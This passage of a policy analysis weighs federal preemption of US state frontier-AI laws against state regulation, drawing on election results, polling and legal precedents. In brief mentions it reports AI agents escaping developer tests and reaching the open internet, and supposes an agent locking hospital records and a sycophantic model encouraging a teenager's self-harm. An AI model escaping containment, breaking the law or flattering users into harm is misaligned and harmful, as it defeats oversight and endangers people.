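Crenshaw, of the US Chamber of Commerce, another business lobby, cites a projection that Colorado's AI Act would leave the state with 40,000 fewer jobs and $7 billion less output. Colorado replaced the act before it took effect, so nobody can test the projection.

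The costs behind these poor estimates are real. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2025) accepts that federal preemption would in principle give developers consistent rules and spare small firms high compliance costs, although it opposed the draft bill of June 2026. At the December panel that Keith covered, Matt Schruers, who runs CCIA, gave the example of online safety laws, some of which make companies verify users' ages while others restrict the personal information they can collect to do it.

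The frontier laws don't conflict in that way. A company can satisfy all three reporting deadlines by meeting the shortest, and hiring an auditor for Illinois breaks no rule in California. WilmerHale advises companies to build one compliance programme around the elements that AI laws share. Orlando Advocate's *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill* quotes the 130 groups as writing that states had "intentionally harmonized" their laws and that the feared patchwork "has not materialized". Their claim is largely true of the frontier laws but overstated for AI laws in general. A company with $500 million in revenue might spend some money and staff time on an extra audit or report, but nothing close to hundreds of billions of dollars.

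### The case for the states

Many state politicians would rather Congress handled the risk. Daniel Didech, an Illinois state representative, said strong federal regulation of catastrophic risk would be preferable to 50 state laws, but that federal inaction had left states with "no choice but to try to fill in the gaps" (interview quoted in CBS News, *With new Democratic Congress incoming, Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal*).

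Opponents can answer that Congress may have deliberately chosen not to act. Some members think new rules would do more harm than good, and a state that regulates anyway partly defeats their policy. However, in 2025 Congress also dropped two moratoriums that would have overridden the states, and if its inaction counts as a decision, that applies to preemption too. Didech's argument loses its force once Congress passes an adequate law, but Keith reports that neither the Utah legislator Doug Fiefia nor Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, expected one within a year.

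Delay is especially harmful while AI is changing quickly. If the length of tasks AI can do doubles every four months, it will grow about 500-fold during a three-year bar on state laws, or about 35-fold if it doubles every seven months. A bar that seemed safe when Congress voted could leave states unable to respond to systems that nobody had in mind at the time.

State laws go out of date too, and some legislatures are slow to update them. The Texas legislature normally meets only once every two years. But one state can act while the others are out of session, and New York has given an office the power to write new rules without waiting for legislators. A federal agency with the same power could be even quicker, because its rules would apply to every developer at once. Whichever government has an agency that is allowed and willing to act can therefore respond faster.

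Fiefia calls the states "laboratories of democracy". The idea goes back to Justice Louis Brandeis, who wrote in 1932 that a state could try an experiment "without risk to the rest of the country". That condition fails for engineered epidemics, since a state that experimented with weak rules would put everyone else at risk. It would also be a poor experiment, because the same few companies follow all three frontier laws. A company that becomes more careful because of the Illinois audit will be more careful in California too. Catastrophes will also, hopefully, be too rare to compare results between states.

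States can still learn about smaller things, such as whether auditors find problems that companies missed and whether a 72-hour deadline produces useful reports or hurried ones. Congress can then copy what works. WilmerHale points out that Scott Wiener, who wrote California's law, and Manny Rutinel, a sponsor of Colorado's original AI Act, have both won seats in the House.

The last argument for the states is that a single weak national rule would fail everywhere at once. Suppose federal inspectors and state auditors would each miss one dangerous model in five. If their mistakes were unrelated, only one in 25 would get past both. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, made a similar point about politics when he called state lawmakers "a backstop for tech accountability", as quoted by MeriTalk.

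The calculation overstates the benefit of a second inspection if both sets of inspectors read the same company documents and use the same tests, because they will tend to make the same mistakes. A second inspection adds most when the inspector looks for something different. A company's safety staff also have limited time, so ten nearly identical state reports could make the public less safe than one good federal inspection. This argument supports having a few states with distinctive rules more than having 50 states that require nearly the same form.

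### What state officials asked for

In their letter, 203 state lawmakers opposed the three-year bar on certain state laws in the House discussion draft of June 2026. According to Senator Michael Moore's *203 Legislators Announce Opposition to Proposed AI Regulation Moratorium Policy* (2026), the signatories came from 42 states and were led by Moore, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Louis Blessing, an Ohio Republican. They mainly wanted to protect children, workers, artists and consumers, and most of the harms that concerned them are much more local than an epidemic.

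The 26 attorneys general who wrote to Congress in September were more worried about catastrophe. They cited the Hugging Face breach and admissions by Anthropic and Meta that their agents had also got onto the open internet and broken the law. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans* (2026), they wanted federal oversight of safety testing, a government-led response to incidents with public findings, and safety decisions made by people who don't have to maximise profit. They also wanted international cooperation to pace AI development and prevent "harmful superintelligence".

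The attorneys general therefore accept most of the case for federal regulation. But they also asked Congress to ban preemption of state laws and to let state officials enforce the federal rules. The ban would go further than Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, which would set a federal minimum and override weaker state laws. However, a weaker state rule would add little safety if companies already had to obey a stronger federal one, so preempting it would mostly save paperwork.

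The National Governors Association suggested a way to divide the work on 22 November. Two Democrats and two Republicans lead its AI council, which has the combative name "Governors Council to Secure American AI Dominance". But Wes Moore, the Maryland governor who chairs the association, said that "humans must stay in control" (National Governors Association, *Governors Call for AI Action*, 2026). He had started the group because of federal inaction, saying that governors "cannot just sit on our hands" (Sloan, *Wes Moore forms bipartisan governors group on AI, citing federal inaction*, 2026).

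Under the governors' plan, the federal government would handle national and international risks that arise as companies develop AI, and states would govern how people and organisations use it. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘Humans must stay in control’*, reports that the governors also want independent safety reviews of advanced models and mandatory reporting of serious incidents. They want safeguards that match the evidence of risk and rules that don't favour large companies over small ones.

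Read strictly, this plan would make the federal government responsible for what the California, New York and Illinois laws cover, because those laws regulate developers. Yet the governors also urged Congress to be careful about overriding state laws. Townhall's *Governors Admit They Don't Understand AI* (2026) reports that they will judge any preemption proposal against their association's existing principles of federalism. The two positions are compatible if the states keep their frontier laws until an adequate federal one exists. Fiefia takes roughly this view. He wants the federal government to handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, but he plans to reintroduce his own bill on them.

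### Three test cases

Suppose a man in Ohio uses a new AI model to solve the laboratory problems that had stopped him from growing a dangerous virus for an attack. The best time to prevent this is before the model's release, when federal experts could test it using classified information about weapons. Ohio's health department would investigate the first infections, but by then some of the infected might have boarded planes.

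The governors' division of responsibility is right for this risk, provided the federal government does its part, which its voluntary reviews don't yet ensure. If Congress took this subject from the states but didn't require biological testing, it would give responsibility to the right level of government without ensuring that the risk was managed.

A 14-year-old in Ohio tells a companion app that she wants to hurt herself, and it encourages her. A small firm built the app on a large developer's model. This looks like a matter for the state, which already handles consumer protection and most injury claims. Its courts can hear from the family, and the harm doesn't spread to other states as a virus would.

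But the cause may lie in how the model was developed. If the large developer trained its model to agree with users, the app could be dangerous despite the small firm's precautions. Ohio would then have to choose between regulating only the app and telling the developer how to train its model, a power the governors' plan appears to leave to Washington. A lawsuit partly avoids this problem, because a court can make the developer pay damages without prescribing a training method. The June draft and the FRONTIER Act both leave states some power over products for children, but a broader bar on state law could block even lawsuits. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Ten Years of Total Immunity* argued that a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws would have blocked claims for injury and wrongful death.

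If an AI agent broke into an Ohio hospital's computers and locked its patient records, forcing surgeons to postpone operations, the governors' plan would put a different government in charge depending on whether the harm came from the AI's development or its use. The harm would come from development if the agent had escaped from a developer's test, as OpenAI's agents did in July, and from use if a customer had given it too much freedom. Patients would suffer equally in both cases.

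Investigators might need weeks to learn which had happened. Meanwhile, Ohio would have to keep the hospital running, and federal officials would have to trace the agent across state lines and warn other hospitals. Both governments need the incident report on the first day, before either knows which of them is responsible. Although the boundary between development and use can determine who writes the rules in advance, it is a bad basis for assigning emergency response.

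### The nuclear precedent

American law already divides power over one dangerous technology, nuclear energy. Under the Atomic Energy Act, the federal government controls the radiation safety of reactors, and states can't impose stricter safety standards. States decide whether they need a new power station, where it may go and what customers pay for electricity.

The Supreme Court applied this division in *Pacific Gas and Electric v. State Energy Resources Commission*, its 1983 ruling on California's block on new nuclear plants. The Court upheld the law because the state had an economic reason for it. A plant with nowhere to put its waste might have to shut, leaving customers to pay for it.

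An AI law of this kind would still let states slow AI down for reasons unrelated to catastrophe. They couldn't set safety standards for AI models, but they could refuse to connect a data centre that would raise household electricity bills. According to Sloan, the Republican governors of Utah and Texas have already cracked down on data centre development.

States also kept their injury law. In *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee* (1984), the Court held that federal nuclear law did not prevent a $10 million award of punitive damages under state law, after plutonium had contaminated a worker and her home. Applying the same rule to AI would help the family in the chatbot case even if only the federal government could regulate training.

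The nuclear precedent is weaker support for preempting state AI laws today. When the federal government kept states out of nuclear safety, it already licensed reactors and employed inspectors, but it has no such system for AI. The comparison is also limited because a company can copy an AI model in minutes, unlike a reactor, which stays in one place.

Federal control also carries a risk, because the agency in charge may have to promote the industry it regulates. The Atomic Energy Commission had to both promote and regulate nuclear power, and Congress split the two jobs in 1974 after years of criticism that the commission was too lenient. The FRONTIER Act would put AI safety in the Commerce Department, whose main purpose is to help American business.

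### The European division

The European Union's AI Act comes closer to what the governors proposed. The European Commission supervises general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, and can demand documents, evaluate models and fine their developers. National authorities supervise most uses, such as software that screens job applicants. The Act presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws.

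However, Europe divides the supervision of AI among its member countries much more than the power to write the rules. Member countries enforce one common law and generally can't add their own requirements on the subjects it covers, though they can give workers stronger protection. In American terms, this is close to a federal ceiling, a standard that states can't exceed. Under the European model, American states would lose most of the power that the 203 lawmakers wanted to keep.

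Congress couldn't copy the arrangement exactly either. The European Union can require each member country to appoint an authority to enforce the Act, but the Supreme Court has held that Congress may not order state officials to run a federal programme. Hung (2026), a law article on the failed ten-year moratorium, examines this limit and finds persistent pressure to centralise power at the states' expense. Congress could instead invite state attorneys general to enforce federal AI rules, as the 26 requested. Only some would accept, so enforcement would vary from state to state.

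Europe also has trouble with the chatbot case. The Commission can supervise a product as well as the model behind it when the same company makes both. It might therefore handle a case in which a large developer's own chatbot harmed a child, while national officials would mainly handle one in which the harm came from a small firm's app using the same model. A parent would find this distinction strange, but it lets one authority examine the whole product when one company controls it.

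### What each description implies

Someone who thinks AI could end human life has a strong reason to want federal and international rules, because a disaster caused by one developer could reach everyone. States may still have reason to act, because even a partial safeguard in Illinois is better than none, unless it drives developers to places with weaker rules or persuades Congress that federal rules are unnecessary.

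People who see a race with China tend to want one national rule so that companies can move quickly, but one demanding federal rule could delay companies more than three undemanding state ones. A federal licence that took six months to obtain, for example, would slow the next American model far more than the existing state laws do. Concern about the race is therefore a reason to oppose rules that cause long delays, whether they are state or federal.

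Preempting state laws on frontier AI would do little to get a new diagnostic tool into a clinic. Many obstacles to using AI in medicine come from professional licensing and hospital rules, which states would mostly keep under every federal proposal so far. This weakens the similar argument that preemption could save lives by bringing abundance sooner.

If AI is an ordinary technology, governments should adapt existing institutions to handle it, but that doesn't settle whether those institutions should be state or federal. Both levels of government regulate ordinary technologies. With cars, for example, federal officials set safety standards for new vehicles and states license drivers.

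Critics of industry hype distrust any national bargain companies help to write, so they often look to state officials who are already enforcing the law. But companies also lobby state governments. Broadband Breakfast reports that the trade group CCIA opposed a broad AI bill in Connecticut and then unsuccessfully asked the governor to veto it. A small legislature with few technical staff may be easier to mislead than Congress, and some of the abuses these critics describe involve national companies too large for one state to discipline.

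States run schools and enforce many workplace rules, which is also a reason to let them handle AI's effects on children and workers. The argument is stronger for children. Ohio can ban a dangerous chatbot for minors without losing much, but if it taxed companies for replacing staff with AI, some could move to Indiana. A state can't do much by itself about a national loss of jobs, and it would probably need federal money to support those put out of work.

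## Does the way the risk is described change what voters and lawmakers do?

A description of AI may support the case for state or federal rules without persuading anyone. In experiments, warnings about AI change how worried people feel, but there is much less evidence that any description has changed a vote in an election or in Congress.

### Experiments on the public

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested the claim, made by critics of AI hype, that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI does now. It reports three experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate harms or praised its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more afraid of catastrophe, but no less concerned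 about present harms such as biased systems. Overall, people worried more about present harms than about catastrophe.

That is good evidence against the claim as it applies to the public. It is weaker evidence about lawmakers, because people answering a survey can rate every danger as serious, while a congressional committee has limited time for hearings. A warning about extinction could still push biased hiring software off the committee's agenda, even if voters cared about it as much as before.

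Worried people also don't necessarily act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people to find out which warnings would lead people to put pressure on politicians. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, and messages about extinction had the least in every demographic group.

Three psychological tendencies may explain why people pay little attention to the risk from advanced AI. People avoid thinking about their own deaths, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to engage with a danger unlike anything they have experienced. Online searches for "AI regulation" stayed close to zero for years, then rose in August 2025 after news reports linked a teenager's suicide to a chatbot.

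*The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, is a counterexample because it influenced public opinion even though its subject was just as grim. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that viewers could imagine what the film showed because they had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and many remembered the Second World War. If they are right, the Hugging Face breach of July 2026 may have made loss of control easier to imagine. The message test was run too early to detect any such change.

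The four researchers work for organisations that run campaigns or promote policies, and they were looking for a message that worked. But they say that early warnings of mortal danger moved them to act, so they had no obvious wish to see those warnings fail. A repeat of the test by people with no campaign to run would be more convincing.

They also make a larger claim, that people mobilised by everyday harms will demand rules that also reduce catastrophic risk. The message test didn't examine this. Someone angry about losing a job to AI might want retraining or a tax on automation, and not care whether a developer hires a safety auditor.

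Most people seem to want safety rules of some kind. In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg asked 14,239 people in seven countries to choose between invented proposals for regulating AI, shown in pairs (*Governing Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Each proposal put either safety or innovation first, relied on either governments or companies, and worked either nationally or internationally. Proposals that put safety first won about 56% of the time, and those that put innovation first about 44%. The other two features mattered only about a quarter as much.

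American respondents preferred safety and government authority, but had no clear preference between national and international rules. The experiment didn't cover state and federal rules. Its proposals concerned AI in workplaces, policing and warfare, so it is only indirect evidence about rules for frontier developers.

Lundgren and Tallberg found that respondents who saw AI as risky had a stronger preference for safety. This is consistent with frightening descriptions changing people's views on policy, but the study did not test that, because it varied the proposals and not the descriptions of AI. People who already favoured strict rules on technology may have been more likely to call AI risky.

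### The November 2026 elections

Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress on 3 November. CNA's *US Democrats reach 260 House seats after midterm elections* reports that by 4 December they had 260 of the 435 House seats, their highest total since 1993, and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. Lee's (2026) *Democrats Have Secured the Largest House Majority in More Than 30 Years* gives the same House figure. Republicans will probably win the two undecided seats, both in Louisiana, in runoffs on 12 December.

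NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that two-thirds of voters in NBC's exit poll thought AI would do society more harm than good. Lau and colleagues add that more than half of voters in the same poll said AI and data centres had strongly influenced their choice of candidate. An October survey, described in ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026), had similar results on both subjects.

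The figure for candidate choice is less impressive than it looks. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports a separate exit poll in which over half of voters called AI data centres a major factor, but about nine in ten said the same of government corruption, and a similar share said it of the cost of living. When voters had to pick one issue, the economy came first and the state of democracy second.

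Democrats would probably have done well without AI as an issue. Most voters thought that Trump's tariffs had hurt the economy and that attacking Iran had been a mistake, and CBS News (2026) calls the election a referendum on him. In September, *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical* (Boudreau, 2026) had found that only 16% of Americans named AI as a policy priority, more than double the share in December but far below the share who named the cost of living or jobs.

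### Electricity bills or superintelligence?

Voters in ten states also decided 41 local measures on data centres. They favoured limits in 40 of them, approving 27 measures and rejecting 13 (Bonatesta, 2026, *Voters favored limiting data center development*). The approved measures included five complete bans and twelve partial ones. Nine of the 40 results were non-binding.

In Ohio, which had the most data center ballot measures, people mainly talked about electricity bills. They also complained about noise, pollution, water use and officials who kept projects secret, according to WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026). WVXU lists no complaints about machines escaping human control. Restrictions passed with 80% of the vote in the city of Trenton and 87% in Perry.

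The 40 results overstate opposition in the country as a whole, because places that hold such votes usually have a project planned nearby and neighbours organised against it. A national survey in August 2026 is a better guide. *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*, written for Talking Points Memo by the researchers who ran the survey, reports that 65% of 1,000 adults opposed a data centre in their community, including 52% of Republicans. Asked to explain in their own words, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% utility costs. Another 13% expressed broad distrust of AI or the companies behind it. Anyone worried about superintelligence would probably be in that last group, along with people who distrust AI for other reasons.

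The two kinds of concern overlap. CBS News found that voters who thought AI would do more harm than good opposed local data centres, while those who expected it to help were more open to them. A general dislike of AI could make people less willing to tolerate higher electricity bills, or the bills could have caused the dislike.

NBC combined AI and data centres in one question, so its result can't be used to separate these concerns. CBS asked about data centres alone and also got a figure of just over half, so concern about data centres could account for most of NBC's result. Pollsters could learn more by asking voters to choose between a candidate who promised lower electricity bills and one who promised safety tests for frontier models.

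The difference matters because the two concerns call for different laws. Many of the Midwestern measures cap a data centre's power demand at 25 megawatts, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot*. The 25,000 chips in the earlier training example would need roughly 35 megawatts, including cooling, so Trenton's cap would keep them out, but the developer could train the same model in another county. Voters moved by everyday problems have so far chosen remedies for those problems, which is a difficulty for Trippenbach and colleagues' strategy.

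Politicians can still try to connect the two. In his victory speech, Senator Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, attacked "tech titans" who build bunkers while warning that their products could cause human extinction. That line appeals both to people who resent billionaires and to those who fear AI. If Ossoff later votes for strict rules on frontier models, it will be hard to tell which group he was responding to.

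Opposition to data centres may have won the Democrats some votes. In the August survey, 48% of opponents planned to vote for the Democratic House candidate and 25% for the Republican. The researchers still found a link between opposition and voting intention after allowing for party, ideology and demographic differences, though they couldn't rule out other causes. Most Republicans also opposed a local data centre, according to CBS News, but Republicans still voted overwhelmingly for their own party.

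### Political spending

Two networks of political groups spent heavily on these elections. Leading the Future, whose donors include the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
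|---|---|---|
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates for Congress backed | 48 | 17 |
| Candidates who won | 41, with two races uncalled at the time | 10 |

These totals come from NDTV Profit, and Public First supplied its own figure. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites a tracker that counts only $79 million, but the tracker covers just House and Senate races. The groups also spent elsewhere, including more than $2 million from Leading the Future on the Florida governor's race.

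Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats, so its higher success rate doesn't show that its message was more popular. Among competitive races in the general election, it spent the most on supporting Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline". The nickname tied Graham to data centers, which were unpopular, and voters could understand it without having an opinion on superintelligence.

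The most expensive race was a Democratic congressional primary in New York in June. Leading the Future spent over $8 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future's spending may have helped keep one advocate of regulation out of Congress, but it didn't replace him with an opponent of regulation.

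Campaign donors who want no AI regulation can succeed more easily in Congress than in elections, because they need only enough sympathetic lawmakers to block a bill. Jesse Hunt, a spokesman for Leading the Future, pointed out after the election that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate.

### Do politicians' descriptions predict their positions?

We can use the preemption dispute to compare how politicians describe AI with what they do about it. The table covers ten politicians with enough of a record on both to compare.

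| Politician | Main description of advanced AI | Position on state AI laws |
|---|---|---|
| Donald Trump, Republican president | A race to win, with warnings of disaster a "hoax" | Override them |
| Ted Cruz, Republican, Texas | A technology nobody can slow down | Override them, though he voted to drop the 2025 moratorium on state laws once it was lost |
| Erin Houchin, Republican, Indiana | A race with China, in which AI has also escaped a developer's tests | Override rules on frontier developers |
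| Jay Obernolte, Republican, California | A source of catastrophic risk that needs one national standard | Override rules on frontier developers |
| Lori Trahan, Democrat, Massachusetts | A source of catastrophic risk | Override frontier rules in June and July 2026, but only weaker ones by November |
| Bernie Sanders, independent, Vermont | A threat to jobs and human survival | Voted to drop the 2025 moratorium, then proposed a federal ban on superintelligence |
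| Josh Hawley, Republican, Missouri | Part of a "transhumanist revolution" | Opposed the 2025 moratorium |
| Marsha Blackburn, Republican, Tennessee | A danger to children and privacy | Opposed the 2025 moratorium after negotiating a shorter one |
| Maria Cantwell, Democrat, Washington | A source of deepfakes, robocalls and unsafe cars | Opposed the 2025 moratorium, but wanted a national framework |
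| Doug Fiefia, Republican, Utah legislature | A severe risk, including to children | Keep state laws until there is an adequate federal one |

Politicians who describe AI as a race tend to support overriding state AI laws, as Trump, Cruz and Houchin do. Cruz belongs in this group because he treats slowing down as impossible. Politicians who talk mainly about children or present harms opposed the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws.

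Fear of catastrophe is a poor predictor of which policies officials support. Obernolte and Fiefia are both Republicans who take catastrophic risk seriously, but Obernolte would override the kind of state law that Fiefia is trying to pass. Houchin cited the Hugging Face breach to argue for a federal bill that overrides state rules. The 26 attorneys general who wrote to Congress in September cited the same breach, but asked Congress not to override any state rules.

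The Senate's 99–1 vote in 2025 is weak evidence about any individual, because almost everyone voted the same way. The ten politicians are also a small sample and were not chosen at random. Someone else might sort them differently, since most politicians describe AI in several ways. The survey of congressional statements covered far more people, but it didn't record their views on state laws.

Even among those who talk about a race, the policy position could have come before the description. A politician who already wants to override state laws has a good reason to mention China, since the need to beat China is a more popular argument than companies' dislike of those laws.

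### Party, office and home state

Party explains part of the pattern. The four politicians in the table who clearly want to override state rules are all Republicans. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that Democratic and Republican officials expected AI to have similar effects but differed much more over what to do about them. This suggests that a shared description of the danger won't necessarily produce agreement on the remedy.

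Those surveys covered 524 elected county, city and township officials in April and May 2022 and 504 in May and June 2023. Support for government regulation of AI rose from 56% to 74% overall and from 43% to 68% among Republicans. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys, so the rise may reflect what officials saw AI do more than how anyone described it. The surveys are also more than three years old, and more than half of the officials felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI.

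Seventeen Republican governors opposed the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws. Their office explains this better than their party does, because governors and state legislators lose power when Congress overrides them. State officials have defended that power while talking about children, workers, artists, catastrophe and human control, which suggests that they care less about how the risk is described than about who gets to decide.

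Byron Donalds, a Republican congressman who won Florida's governorship in November, may be an example. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements supporting him, yet he ended up favouring state AI regulation. His new job is one obvious reason, though he may also have been responding to voters or other Republicans in Florida.

Donalds's case is a reason not to assume that donors get what they pay for. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the network's main beneficiaries, also called for federal guardrails and said AI could "destroy our kids". Jimmy Panetta, a California Democrat who received nearly $600,000 in support, is closer to the network's view, since he stresses American innovation and competitiveness. But donors tend to support politicians who already agree with them, so Panetta might have said the same without the money.

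Donors can also influence policy through access. Franzen (2026), in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*, notes that Brockman gave $25 million to a group aligned with Trump in 2025, and cites a report that Mark Zuckerberg circulated language that ended up in the White House's voluntary accord on AI safety. If accurate, that report is fairly direct evidence that a company shaped a policy. It doesn't show that money created Trump's hostility to regulation, because the 2024 Republican platform had already promised to repeal Biden's executive order on AI.

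Home-state industry is no better as a general explanation. Cruz and Cantwell both represent states with large technology companies, but they led opposite sides of the fight over the moratorium. Obernolte, whose bill would override state frontier laws, and Scott Wiener, who wrote the best-known of those laws, are both California politicians. Local industry may matter in particular cases. For example, Blackburn had a Tennessee law to defend, passed in 2024 to protect musicians' voices from AI imitation.

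Children's safety has had the clearest effect on the text of federal proposals, since both Trump's executive order and the FRONTIER Act make exceptions for it. Arguing for children's safety therefore seems to help protect laws about children, but it didn't save Fiefia's Utah bill, which also contained rules for frontier developers.

Politicians may exempt child safety laws because of how the risk is framed. They may also do so because they think those laws work, or because states have more experience with harm to children than with engineered viruses.

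### What would show that a description changed a position?

The most convincing test would be an experiment that randomly assigned lawmakers to briefings with the same facts about AI but different emphasis. One briefing might stress a race with China, another a danger to children and a third a loss of control. Researchers would then compare the lawmakers' bills and votes over the following year, since what politicians say straight after a briefing may only be politeness. None of the studies above did this with lawmakers. Hoes and Gilardi come closest, but they measured the public's worries rather than anyone's decisions.

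Without an experiment, we would need to see a politician change how they describe the risk and then change their position, with no new event, donor, office or election in between. Private notes or messages showing why they changed position would help a great deal.

The closest example of a lawmaker being influenced by how the risk was described is Lori Trahan, who agreed to work with Obernolte after Anthropic announced Mythos. Anthropic had restricted access to the model, so most politicians knew about its hacking abilities mainly from the company's description, which could plausibly have influenced her. But Anthropic was describing real abilities, and she may have joined mainly because Obernolte's bill gave her a chance to write federal rules.

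The way the risk was described explains her later move to a federal floor much less well. She made that move 16 days after her party won the House, while she was still warning about the same risks. The election had made her less dependent on Republican votes in the House, though unions and state lawmakers had also been pressing Congress for months to leave state laws alone.

Nathaniel Moran, who asked about a "red line" at the June 2025 hearing, now helps lead the House's new AI caucus. The testimony he heard that day may have influenced him, but he was already studying the subject, and the Hugging Face breach happened between the hearing and the caucus's formation.

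The new Congress will provide a small test of whether lawmakers' positions depend on the office they hold. Wiener and Manny Rutinel both wrote state AI laws and will enter the House in January 2027, where they will gain power over federal rules and lose their direct stake in state ones. If they start to favour a federal ceiling on state laws while describing AI as they did before, their new office will explain the shift better than their choice of words. If they keep defending stricter state laws, that would suggest they were not just protecting their own power before, though pride in the laws they wrote might still have influenced them.
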